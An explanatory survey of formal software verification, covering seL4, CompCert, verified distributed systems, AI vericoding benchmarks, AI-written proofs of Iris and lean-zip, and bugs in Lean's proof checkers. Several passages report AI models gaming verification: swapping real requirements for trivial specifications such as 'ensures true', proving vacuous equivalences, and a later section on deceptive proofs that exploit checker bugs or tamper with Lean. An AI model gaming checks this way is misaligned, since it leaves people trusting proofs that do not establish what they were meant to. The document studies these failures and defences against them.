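To prove refinement, the team treated each description as a machine that moves from state to state. A fixed relation defines which detailed states match which abstract ones. The proof must show that if a detailed state s matches an abstract state σ, and the detailed machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If the starting states also match, induction shows that the abstract machine can follow the detailed one for any number of steps. Refinement is also transitive, so because the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, the C code refines the abstract specification.

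The matching argument works only for states that the kernel can reach, and ruling out the others takes invariants. Binary search needed one main invariant, but seL4 needed more than 150. Some of them justify shortcuts in the code. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing may still refer to the block's old contents. Searching all of memory would take too long, so seL4 checks only whether the block's capability has any descendants in a tree that records which capability came from which. The check is a single pointer comparison. It is enough because any object still in use has a capability somewhere, and every capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own, so if there are no descendants, nothing in the block is in use. References can also be traced in both directions, so nothing elsewhere can still point into the block.

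About 80% of the work on the first refinement step went into proving invariants. Each invariant must still hold after every kernel operation, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

In the proof's model, other programs can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in a loop, and no malformed request can take it over.

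### From C code to machine code

The 2009 theorem was about C code, so it applied to the running kernel only if the compiler translated that code correctly. The team later removed this assumption by checking the compiler's output. A tool converted each function in the compiled kernel into logic, using a formal semantics of the ARM processor. Two solvers then tried to prove that the result refined the function's C version.

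The check worked with the GCC compiler at a low optimization level for every function in the original proof except those containing special hardware instructions. At the higher level that seL4 normally uses, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The lower level typically made the kernel 15 to 25% slower. The check found no compiler bugs in the kernel, but it did find small mismatches between the team's semantics of C and the compiler's. The trusted base now included the two solvers and the tool that ran them, instead of the whole compiler.

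### What the seL4 proof found, and what it assumed

Before the team began verifying the C code, student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For instance, the code tested for the absence of an interrupt by comparing a value with NULL, although the hardware signals "no interrupt" with the number 255.

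The C code had relatively shallow bugs because the first refinement step had already caught the deeper ones. That step led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix design errors. The team later verified a hand-tuned shortcut for sending messages and found a few more defects in rare cases. Fixing them raised the time for a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, but further tuning brought it down to 227.

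A refinement proof cannot show that the abstract specification describes a good kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". So the group also proved that the specification has security properties people want. One is integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission. Because refinement carries this property down to the C code, the team could prove it about the much simpler abstract specification, which took about seven person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken at least ten times as long.

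Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn another's data without permission, was harder to prove and took about 41 person-months. The difficulty was that the abstract specification leaves some choices open, such as which ready thread runs next. A kernel could base that choice on a secret and still refine the specification, and a program that watches the order of threads could then learn the secret. The team therefore had to remove these open choices from the specification, update the earlier proofs and change the scheduler. The theorem does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

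The proofs also don't cover the code that starts the kernel (about 1,200 lines), the handwritten assembly code, or the management of the processor's caches. They assume that the hardware works as described, which is not always true. On one development board, the team often saw interrupts that the formal model rules out. The model implies that the code handling these interrupts can never run and should be deleted. The model can be changed to allow for the fault, but only after someone notices it.

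### HACMS: an attack on a helicopter in flight

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, examined whether a proven kernel could protect a vehicle full of unproven software. Its largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, reports that in 2013 a red team of professional hackers gained enough control of the original version to crash it or send it anywhere.

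The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission software had been a single large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split the software into separate virtual machines that could exchange data only through narrow channels. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission control parts in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors, as small programs that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux, where everyone expected it to have security holes.

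In February 2017 the new version flew a mission in Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The red team had all the source code and documentation, and the organizers gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine. The red team disrupted some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls. In 2021 DARPA took a quadcopter from the same programme to the hacker convention DEF CON and challenged people to steal it, and according to the seL4 project's website, nobody succeeded.

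The helicopter attack began inside the camera's virtual machine, so it tested whether an intruder who already controlled one part could break into the rest. The integrity theorem rules out this kind of attack. The security analysis, which the article explains using the quadcopter, assumed that the cryptography was sound and excluded radio jamming and attempts to flood the link to the ground station. It also depended on the encryption component behaving correctly, which Ivory alone does not guarantee. No theorem covered the whole system. The argument that only authorized commands could reach the flight computer combined proofs about the kernel with informal reasoning about the design.

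It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proof. The old version was one large program that nobody had designed to resist attackers, and the new one was a set of isolated parts. The same parts on an unverified microkernel might have survived the flight too. The proof adds a reason to expect that other intruders will also fail to break out, even if they try something this red team did not.

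The strategy depends on finding a property that isolation can enforce. seL4 can stop camera software from sending commands to the motors, but it cannot make that software report the camera's data correctly, so the helicopter's mission-control program had to check the data. According to the article, the approach yields less benefit when security depends on the behavior of many components, or of very large ones.

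### CompCert's theorem

Whereas the seL4 team checked a compiler's output, Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved a compiler correct in advance. Their compiler, CompCert, translates most of C into machine code, and its proof is in Rocq. The theorem applies to any source program P that never does anything the C standard leaves undefined. If CompCert compiles P into machine code Q without reporting an error, then every observable behavior of Q is one that P allows. Observable behavior includes what the program reads and writes and whether it stops.

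CompCert's proof is also a refinement proof, with the source program as the specification. This single proof covers every program that CompCert compiles, while the check on seL4's machine code has to run again after each change to the kernel.

The theorem's conditions matter in practice, and seL4 does not meet them. Like most kernels, it deliberately breaks the C standard in a few places, for instance by turning plain integers into pointers. CompCert translates those lines as intended, but the theorem does not cover them. When Klein and colleagues first compiled seL4 with CompCert, the kernel crashed immediately. The fault lay outside both the kernel's and the compiler's proofs, in the instructions for linking the compiled pieces together, which relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee.

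### Random programs against eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared CompCert with ordinary compilers by fuzzing them, which means running them on many automatically generated inputs to make them fail. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. Several compilers translate each program, and each compiled version prints a number computed from the final values of the program's variables. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually identifies it without anyone needing to know the right answer in advance.

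A C program may have no single right answer. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of operation with undefined results, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 more where the compiler may choose between several options. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could turn it into programs that produce different results. To avoid this, Csmith builds each test program piece by piece, picking constructs at random from a grammar of C and filling in variables and types. It analyzes which memory each pointer could refer to and discards any piece that might be unsafe. Where the analysis is not enough, it adds runtime checks, for example around arithmetic that could overflow.

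In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC, for instance, compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

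CompCert also had bugs, but none in the parts Leroy had proved. Six of them made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unproven front end, which reads the source text and works out the types. In one case, CompCert compared −1 with a result that can only be 0 or 1. It treated both numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large number, so the comparison came out wrong.

Two other bugs came from the formal semantics of the PowerPC processor. One machine-code instruction contained the number −44,432, but the processor leaves only 16 bits for it, enough for −32,768 to 32,767. The semantics had no such limit, so the invalid instruction was consistent with the proof. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. As with the overflow in binary search, the model allowed larger numbers than the machine does.

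Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They had found many bugs in the same stages of other compilers. By early 2011, Leroy had extended the proof to cover part of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no case where the newest version produced wrong code. Csmith's test programs did not include floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the comparison covers only part of C. Within that part, it is strong evidence for the proof, because Csmith exposed bugs in every other compiler the researchers tested.

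### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

By then, researchers had also written proofs for distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent when some crash or messages arrive late. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three of these verified systems: IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which use Rocq. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, flooding the systems with faulty network traffic and writing their own test cases.

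| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and clients | 11 | Verdi expected one read from the network to return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could cause IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |

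In Chapar, the servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, but the proven algorithm assumed a reliable network. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. A reader might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself, which Chapar's proof was meant to rule out. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a data item, after a line break. The unproven code that passed requests along did not guard against this, so the server gave wrong answers to later requests.

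None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement and the hardest part to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs when they reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs worked for the parts they covered. Most of the 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines of code and specification at the edge of the proven part, which made it practical to search for more. The researchers built a testing kit for those edges that detects 13 of the 16.

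The study covered only three research prototypes. It also excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the verification tools, so it provides little evidence of how often those fail. In a verified product with many users, more of the bugs at the edges of the proof might already have been fixed, as happened with CompCert after Csmith testing.

### The cost of a hand-written proof

*Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives a count of more than 150,000 lines of proof script for seL4's 8,700 lines of C. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026) gives about 200,000 for the finished proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. At that rate, each person proved about two lines of code per working day.

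Klein and colleagues put seL4's total cost, including design, at $362 per line. They expected a second kernel to cost only $127 per line because the tools now existed. That is about twice the standard estimate for a kernel built without any proof. By an industry rule of thumb, certifying software to the second-highest level of a common security standard cost about $1,000 per line, and that level requires less than the seL4 proof provides. The proof was therefore cheap for software that needed such a certificate but expensive for nearly everything else. Even at $127 per line, a program of ten million lines would cost about $1.3 billion.

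That figure holds only if cost rises in proportion to size, which is probably too optimistic, since each new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the others. The team kept the number of invariants down by restricting the design. The proven kernel uses one processor core, avoids several common features of C and ignores interrupts most of the time. In the worst case it could take about half a millisecond to respond to an interrupt, roughly ten times as long as the team thought achievable. A faster response would have required more invariants, most of them hard to prove.

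Changing the program also requires more proof work. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. The worst case was a new kind of capability that a program could use only once, to reply to a message. Adding it changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Hand-written proofs therefore made sense mainly for small programs that rarely change and that much other software depends on. Most of the expense was specialists' time, and AI models have since begun to do their work, including the proof of a compiler pass.

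## How often AI models can write a program together with its proof

Researchers measure how much of this work AI models can do by giving a model a specification and asking for a program along with a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an English description without a proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, far more than any earlier benchmark. Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants powerful hardware to run only proven code.

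### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

The team collected problems from existing verified programs, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. They deleted any existing program and proof from each problem, leaving the specification and a gap to fill. Where a problem had only an English description, a language model wrote the formal specification. Models also translated specifications between the three languages.

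In one task, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers, and must prove that it works for lists of every length. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification says that an empty list has the value 0, and that a list starting with the digit x has the value x plus twice the value of the rest. The program's output must contain only 0s and 1s, and its value must be the sum of the two inputs' values. For example, for the inputs 1, 1 (three) and 1 (one), the output 0, 0, 1 (four) is correct.

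The test included nine models and between 2,100 and 2,400 tasks in each language. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a set of hard problems about large-number arithmetic, and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. A script rejected solutions that used known ways of cheating, such as a command that tells the verifier to skip a proof.

| Language | Best single model | Its success rate | Solved by at least one of the nine |
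|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 18% | 27% |

Dafny's solver finds most of the proof, so the model only has to supply hints such as invariants. Verus, which checks Rust code, also uses a solver, but Rust's integers have a fixed size, unlike Dafny's, so the model must prove that no sum overflows. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have been trained on fewer examples of it, and that the automatic translations often mishandled its number types.

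In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself. The team suspected that models had trained mostly on proofs in mathematics rather than proofs about programs. They also noted that a person using Lean sees the remaining goals change after every step, while they showed the models the state of the proof only five times per task. They did not test these explanations separately, but later results fit the explanation about limited feedback.

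Models were already improving quickly on an easier task, in which they are given the program and only have to add the missing hints. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs, the best model solved 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% about a year later.

### Trying again after an error

Today's agents work in a loop in which the agent writes a proof into a file, a program called a harness runs the checker on it, and the agent revises the proof if the checker rejects it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) illustrates this with a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The proof can use the hypotheses P and Q, and must establish Q and P separately. If the agent offers the hypothesis P as a proof of the goal Q, the checker stops there, and the harness sends back the line number, the error message and the goal that is still open,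 so the agent can see that it needed the hypothesis Q instead.

Their harness also stops any proof step after 300 seconds, since some Rocq commands can search forever. It rejects placeholders, new axioms and altered statements. The agent may retry up to 30 times in the same conversation, so its failed attempts stay in its context.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) measured how much such a loop helps. Yao first repeated the 2025 procedure, in which each attempt starts afresh with only the last failed code and its errors, on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, solved 24.6%. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks a year earlier, so a newer model alone made little difference.

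Yao then let the models reason before answering, keep the whole conversation, and search Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. With ten calls to the model per task, each of which could be a search or a submission, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3%. On average it submitted fewer than the five proofs that the old procedure allowed, so the gain did not come from extra guesses. Yao made all three changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped most. At list prices, the run cost about 15 cents per task.

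Yao gave four of the models up to 50 calls:

| Model | 10 calls | 20 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 79.7% | 89.6% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.6% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.5% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 20.1% | 22.5% | 24.6% |

A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many calls the model was allowed. The clearest example is the 62 tasks about large-number arithmetic, which resemble code in encryption libraries. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after 10 calls, 20 after 20, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Someone who stopped at 20 calls might have concluded that it couldn't solve the remaining tasks.

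Yao suspected that the model stayed with its first approach too long, and built a system to prevent this. One model acts as a director and assigns copies of itself different strategies to try. With 50 calls in total, the best version solved 88.2% of the 423 tasks, fewer than the plain loop. On the large-number tasks, it led for much of the run but finished at 73%, against the loop's 87%. According to Yao, the hardest proofs need long, uninterrupted work on one approach, and the director kept interrupting it.

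The 95% applies only to these 423 tasks. Yao left out the parts of the benchmark in which models had derived specifications from English documentation or Python code. GPT-5.4 may also have seen the tasks in later stages of its training, although its stated knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025 is just before the benchmark came out.

A proven program can also be useless for its purpose. In one response that Yao reproduces, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to add two long binary numbers by converting them to Lean's built-in integers, adding those, and converting the result back. Such a program would meet the specification, because Lean's integers can be as large as necessary. But encryption libraries need special code for large numbers because a processor's own integers are too small.

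### Specifications written by AI models

In these tests, the specification was given as part of the task. A model that also writes the specification can choose one that is trivial to satisfy. In Dafny, for example, every program that finishes satisfies "ensures true". Bursuc and colleagues had to stop models from replacing the real requirement with this one.

Most weak specifications are harder to spot. One exercise in HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short Python problems, asks for a program that sorts the entries of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others in place. A good specification has three conditions: the output contains the same entries as the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the entries at every third position are in ascending order. Without the first condition, a program could overwrite every third entry with zero and still be proved correct.

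Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write Rocq specifications for all 164 problems. They tested the specifications on known input-output pairs, about 756 correct and 10 wrong per problem. A model tried to prove that each correct pair satisfied the specification. If it could also prove that a wrong pair did, the specification was too weak. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 of its 164 specifications (28%) passing every test. The pass rate was 15% for GPT-5 and 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

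These scores are hard to interpret, because a correct specification fails the test if the model can't find the proofs. The researchers also tested 164 specifications that experts had written and reviewed, and only 50 passed all the correct pairs. Gemini's specifications did almost as well on this test. Its most obvious weakness was syntax, since 36 of its specifications did not compile and the procedure gave it no chance to repair them.

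Agents that can run the checker while they work avoid this problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three such agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, on CLEVER, a benchmark with 161 of the same problems in Lean. Every specification the agents wrote compiled. CLEVER then requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a human-written one that the model didn't see while writing its own. The model must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification. The best agent completed all of these steps for 59 problems, while no method in CLEVER's original 2025 evaluation had done so for more than one.

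Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases the specification had "and" where it needed "if … then". Suppose a specification should require that if a list is not empty, the program returns its largest entry. With "and", it requires that the list is not empty and that the program returns its largest entry, which no program can satisfy for an empty list. Two other problems were infeasible because they depended on unsolved mathematical questions, one of them the Collatz conjecture.

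For the 80 problems with a sound human specification, Claude's first attempt was provably equivalent to it in 58 cases. In 12 more, the audit judged Claude's specification to be a reasonable reading of the English text, though it often differed from the human one over what the program should do with inputs outside the intended range. After three rounds with different prompts, the totals were 65 equivalent specifications and 13 other reasonable ones. The figures for strict equivalence are more reliable because the agents judged which other specifications were reasonable. The researchers did inspect Claude's judgments.

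Equivalence proofs also have a loophole. CLEVER's theorem states that any program that meets one specification also meets the other. This is true of any two specifications that no program can meet, whatever they contain. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring an example program that provably meets each specification.

Proving programs correct was the easier part. Given a sound human-written specification, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72 of 78 problems, Claude on 70 and Kimi on 53. But Claude also proved programs correct for 34 problems whose human-written specification was faulty, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more of the errors.

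The vericoding benchmark has similar defects. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The published success rates include these solutions.

### Proofs that break when the code changes

Programmers often reorganize code without changing what it does, for example by moving part of a long function into a helper function. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether proofs still work after such changes. They made 458 altered versions of 185 short Lean programs, and Lean confirmed that each version gives the same result as the original program for every input. They then ran the original proof, unchanged, on each altered version.

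On average, only 4% of the human-written proofs still worked after code was moved into a helper function, compared with 13 to 27% of the proofs by three AI models that specialize in Lean. The theorems were still true, but many of the proofs depended on how the code was organized. A typical proof tells Lean to replace the function's name with its definition and then simplify the result. After the change, the definition contains only a call to the helper, so Lean has nothing to simplify.

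The broken proofs were usually easy to repair. Where the researchers could try changing a single name, that change fixed 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 AI proofs. The human proofs covered 46 simple tasks and were written to check the benchmark rather than to last. The AI models were small, and none proved more than 16% of the original programs correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a frontier agent's proofs would hold up.

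An agent that can write a proof for 15 cents can write a new one after each code change, so fragile proofs are less of a problem than they were for the seL4 team. But reorganizing a short function is a much smaller change than adding seL4's single-use reply capability, so these results don't show whether agents could handle a change that large.

### From short functions to whole systems

Most solutions in the vericoding benchmark have fewer than 100 lines, and Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions were more likely to fail. An agent with an independent 95% chance of proving each function in a 100-function program would prove all of them only about 0.6% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic, since people can give the agent more time or rewrite the functions it fails to prove.

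More importantly, the benchmark supplies a specification for each function, whereas in a system like seL4 someone first has to find specifications that fit together and invariants that every operation preserves. Proofs in such systems also rely on definitions and earlier theorems scattered across many files. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests how well models handle such dependencies, using 500 theorems that are each left in the real Lean project they came from.

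Kan and colleagues tested their agent on Iris, a large Rocq library for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones) in Iris's four core modules, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new proofs without internet access. It proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, and a person only had to start it. Earlier AI systems for Rocq typically proved 12 to 48% of the theorems they tried, and most of those theorems were easier.

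The agent also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard library. An open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, matched Claude on 40 lemmas with short proofs, though it took about seven times as long. It often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines, while Claude wrote some proofs of more than 200 lines.

This is strong evidence that agents can fill in the proofs of a large, difficult project. It doesn't show that they could have created Iris, because experts had already chosen the definitions and divided the theory into thousands of manageable steps. The size of those steps seems to matter. For three files, the Lean version of Iris splits the material into 72 lemmas and the Rocq version into 49. The agent proved 90% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt and 76% of the Rocq ones, although the change of language may explain part of the gap. Claude may also have seen the original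 Rocq proofs in training, but Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line cases.

Agents have also begun to write the steps in between. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Many Claude Code agents work on it in parallel, each in its own copy of the project, and merge their changes. They write specifications as well as proofs and keep shared notes on approaches that failed. The result is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about eight times as long as seL4's finished proof. People mainly have to check the main theorem and the axioms it depends on. An automatic job lists those axioms.

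Other agents have proved a compiler pass correct and done most of the proof work for an out-of-order processor, which rearranges instructions to run faster. In the lf-lean project, agents translated 1,276 statements from Rocq into Lean. These projects show that agents can manage large proofs, but not how often they succeed, because teams rarely publish their agents' failures. Benchmarks include failures, but so far they have mostly used short programs.

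*Pre-QED*, which grew out of the OSS-Verify project, argues that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. Some teams now don't let agents make that decision. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about liblzma, a widely used compression library written in C. Each agent may edit only one proof file and may not change any definition or theorem statement. If an agent finds a goal that can't be proved, it must explain why and propose one correction, which a person accepts or rejects.

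## A compression library proved by AI, and the bugs found afterwards

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, as lean-zip and proved that the new version recovers the data it has compressed. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the library, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The last step, writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one, was still under way.

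Christoph Senjak had already proved a similar theorem in a doctoral thesis (2018). Senjak wrote a compressor in Coq for Deflate, the method at the core of zlib, and proved that decompressing its output restores the original data. The 2026 work was new because a general-purpose AI model did it with little human help.

### The round-trip theorem

In simplified notation, lean-zip's main theorem is:

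```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
    if data has fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes
```

"Data" is any sequence of bytes. "Level" is the setting that trades speed against size, and the theorem covers all 256 values that fit in a byte, although zlib uses only 0 to 9. The "ok" means that decompression succeeds, and the result is exactly the original data.

The one-gigabyte size condition comes from the proof method, not from compression. Proving things about a function in Lean usually requires showing that it finishes. This is often done by giving the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step and stops the function at zero. The proof must then show that the fuel lasts long enough. De Moura explains that the gigabyte limit bounds this fuel, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. De Moura's talk in May 2026 still included the limit, but a June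 talk on Lean's website presented a newer theorem, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the guarantee holds for any data up to that size.

The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. It would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, so on its own it does not specify a compressor. The evidence that lean-zip compresses data comes from tests.

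No specification could require the output to be smaller every time. There are 2^n different inputs of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so two inputs would have to share an output, and the decompressor couldn't recover both. A specification could limit how much the data grows. When zlib can't shrink a block, it stores the block unchanged, which by default adds five bytes per 16 KB block plus six bytes for the whole stream, according to zlib's *Technical Details*. But a program that only copies its input would also meet such a limit.

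The theorem also doesn't refer to the published standard for the zlib format. If lean-zip's compressor and decompressor were based on the same misreading of the standard, they would still reverse each other, but they would fail on files from other programs. De Moura writes that tests find nothing when they are based on the same wrong assumption as the code, and the same is true of a round-trip theorem. Senjak's thesis dealt with this problem by including a formal version of the Deflate standard. Finally, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip's compressor produced, and an attacker would send other data.

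Theorems about a decoder's internal tables can also cover hostile input. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post by an engineer inspired by lean-zip, describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder moves through a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and determines how many bits to read next and what number to add to them to get the next state. Part of the theorem is that any bits lead to a valid state, so the decoder can never look outside the table. Another part is that for any symbol in use and any next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads there. Several AI models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although they had to change the code that builds the table. The engineer called the decoder a toy, and it ran ten times slower than the standard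 program.

### 105 million fuzzing runs

In April 2026, another Claude agent spent a night trying to break lean-zip, a test Kiran Gopinathan (2026) describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan had first deleted the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code had been proved correct might give up early. Gopinathan had also removed the optional links to the original C library.

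The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on the code for compression, decompression and archives. It also built versions of the program with extra checks for memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on past weaknesses in zlib. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two bugs.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking that figure against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that claimed to hold several exabytes crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so this bug comes from a missing specification. A specification would have ruled it out only if its author had thought to cover memory use, because Lean's logic treats memory as unlimited.

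The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles basic jobs such as reserving memory for compiled Lean programs. When a program allocates an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested length for its own records. If the length is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. The program then reads data into that space and can overwrite whatever comes after it. This is the same kind of overflow as in binary search, but it was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean up to that time.

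Both bugs could be reached because the archive reader used the header without checking it. A proof that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have protected lean-zip from both, though other Lean programs could still have triggered the overflow.

Gopinathan compares the result to the Csmith study, which found no bugs in CompCert's proven middle stages. But Csmith checked whether compiled programs gave the right answers, while the lean-zip results concern crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, even without a proof, and Claude gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. The test is therefore stronger evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the round-trip theorem.

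That is still an advantage over C. The change log on zlib's home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists several memory errors that the developers recently fixed. In versions 1.2.8 through 1.3.2, one function could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

### Bugs in the checker

Gopinathan also reported the bug that had made Lean's kernel accept Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The report reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. A proof assistant that accepts even one contradiction is useless, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

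The bug concerned data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. The kernel converts these into a simpler form before checking them. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its values used, the conversion dropped the parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. According to de Moura's postmortem, Kumar's proof put an invalid expression there, one that the independent checker nanoda would also accept because of a separate bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed the nanoda bug a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

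A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these data types was translated from the kernel's code. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents it as a checker written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another bug where independently written code helped. Several versions of the kernel could treat two different expressions as equal because their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) happened to match. Checkers that derived the affected rule themselves rejected the faulty proof. Adding checkers therefore helps only to the extent that their authors haven't copied from each other.

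A proof can also go wrong without any bug in the kernel. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and trust the answer, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-slicing function whose compiled version didn't match its definition. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty piece, but the compiled code gave the whole text. The paper uses this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks, but the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code.

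### Comparator and deliberate deception

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to deceive. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. The distinction matters because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and that code could change what the word "theorem" does or tamper with the copy of Lean on the disk. Looking at the check marks and the list of axioms is usually enough for an honest proof, but for a malicious one the manual recommends Comparator, the tool that checks submissions against a trusted copy of the theorem.

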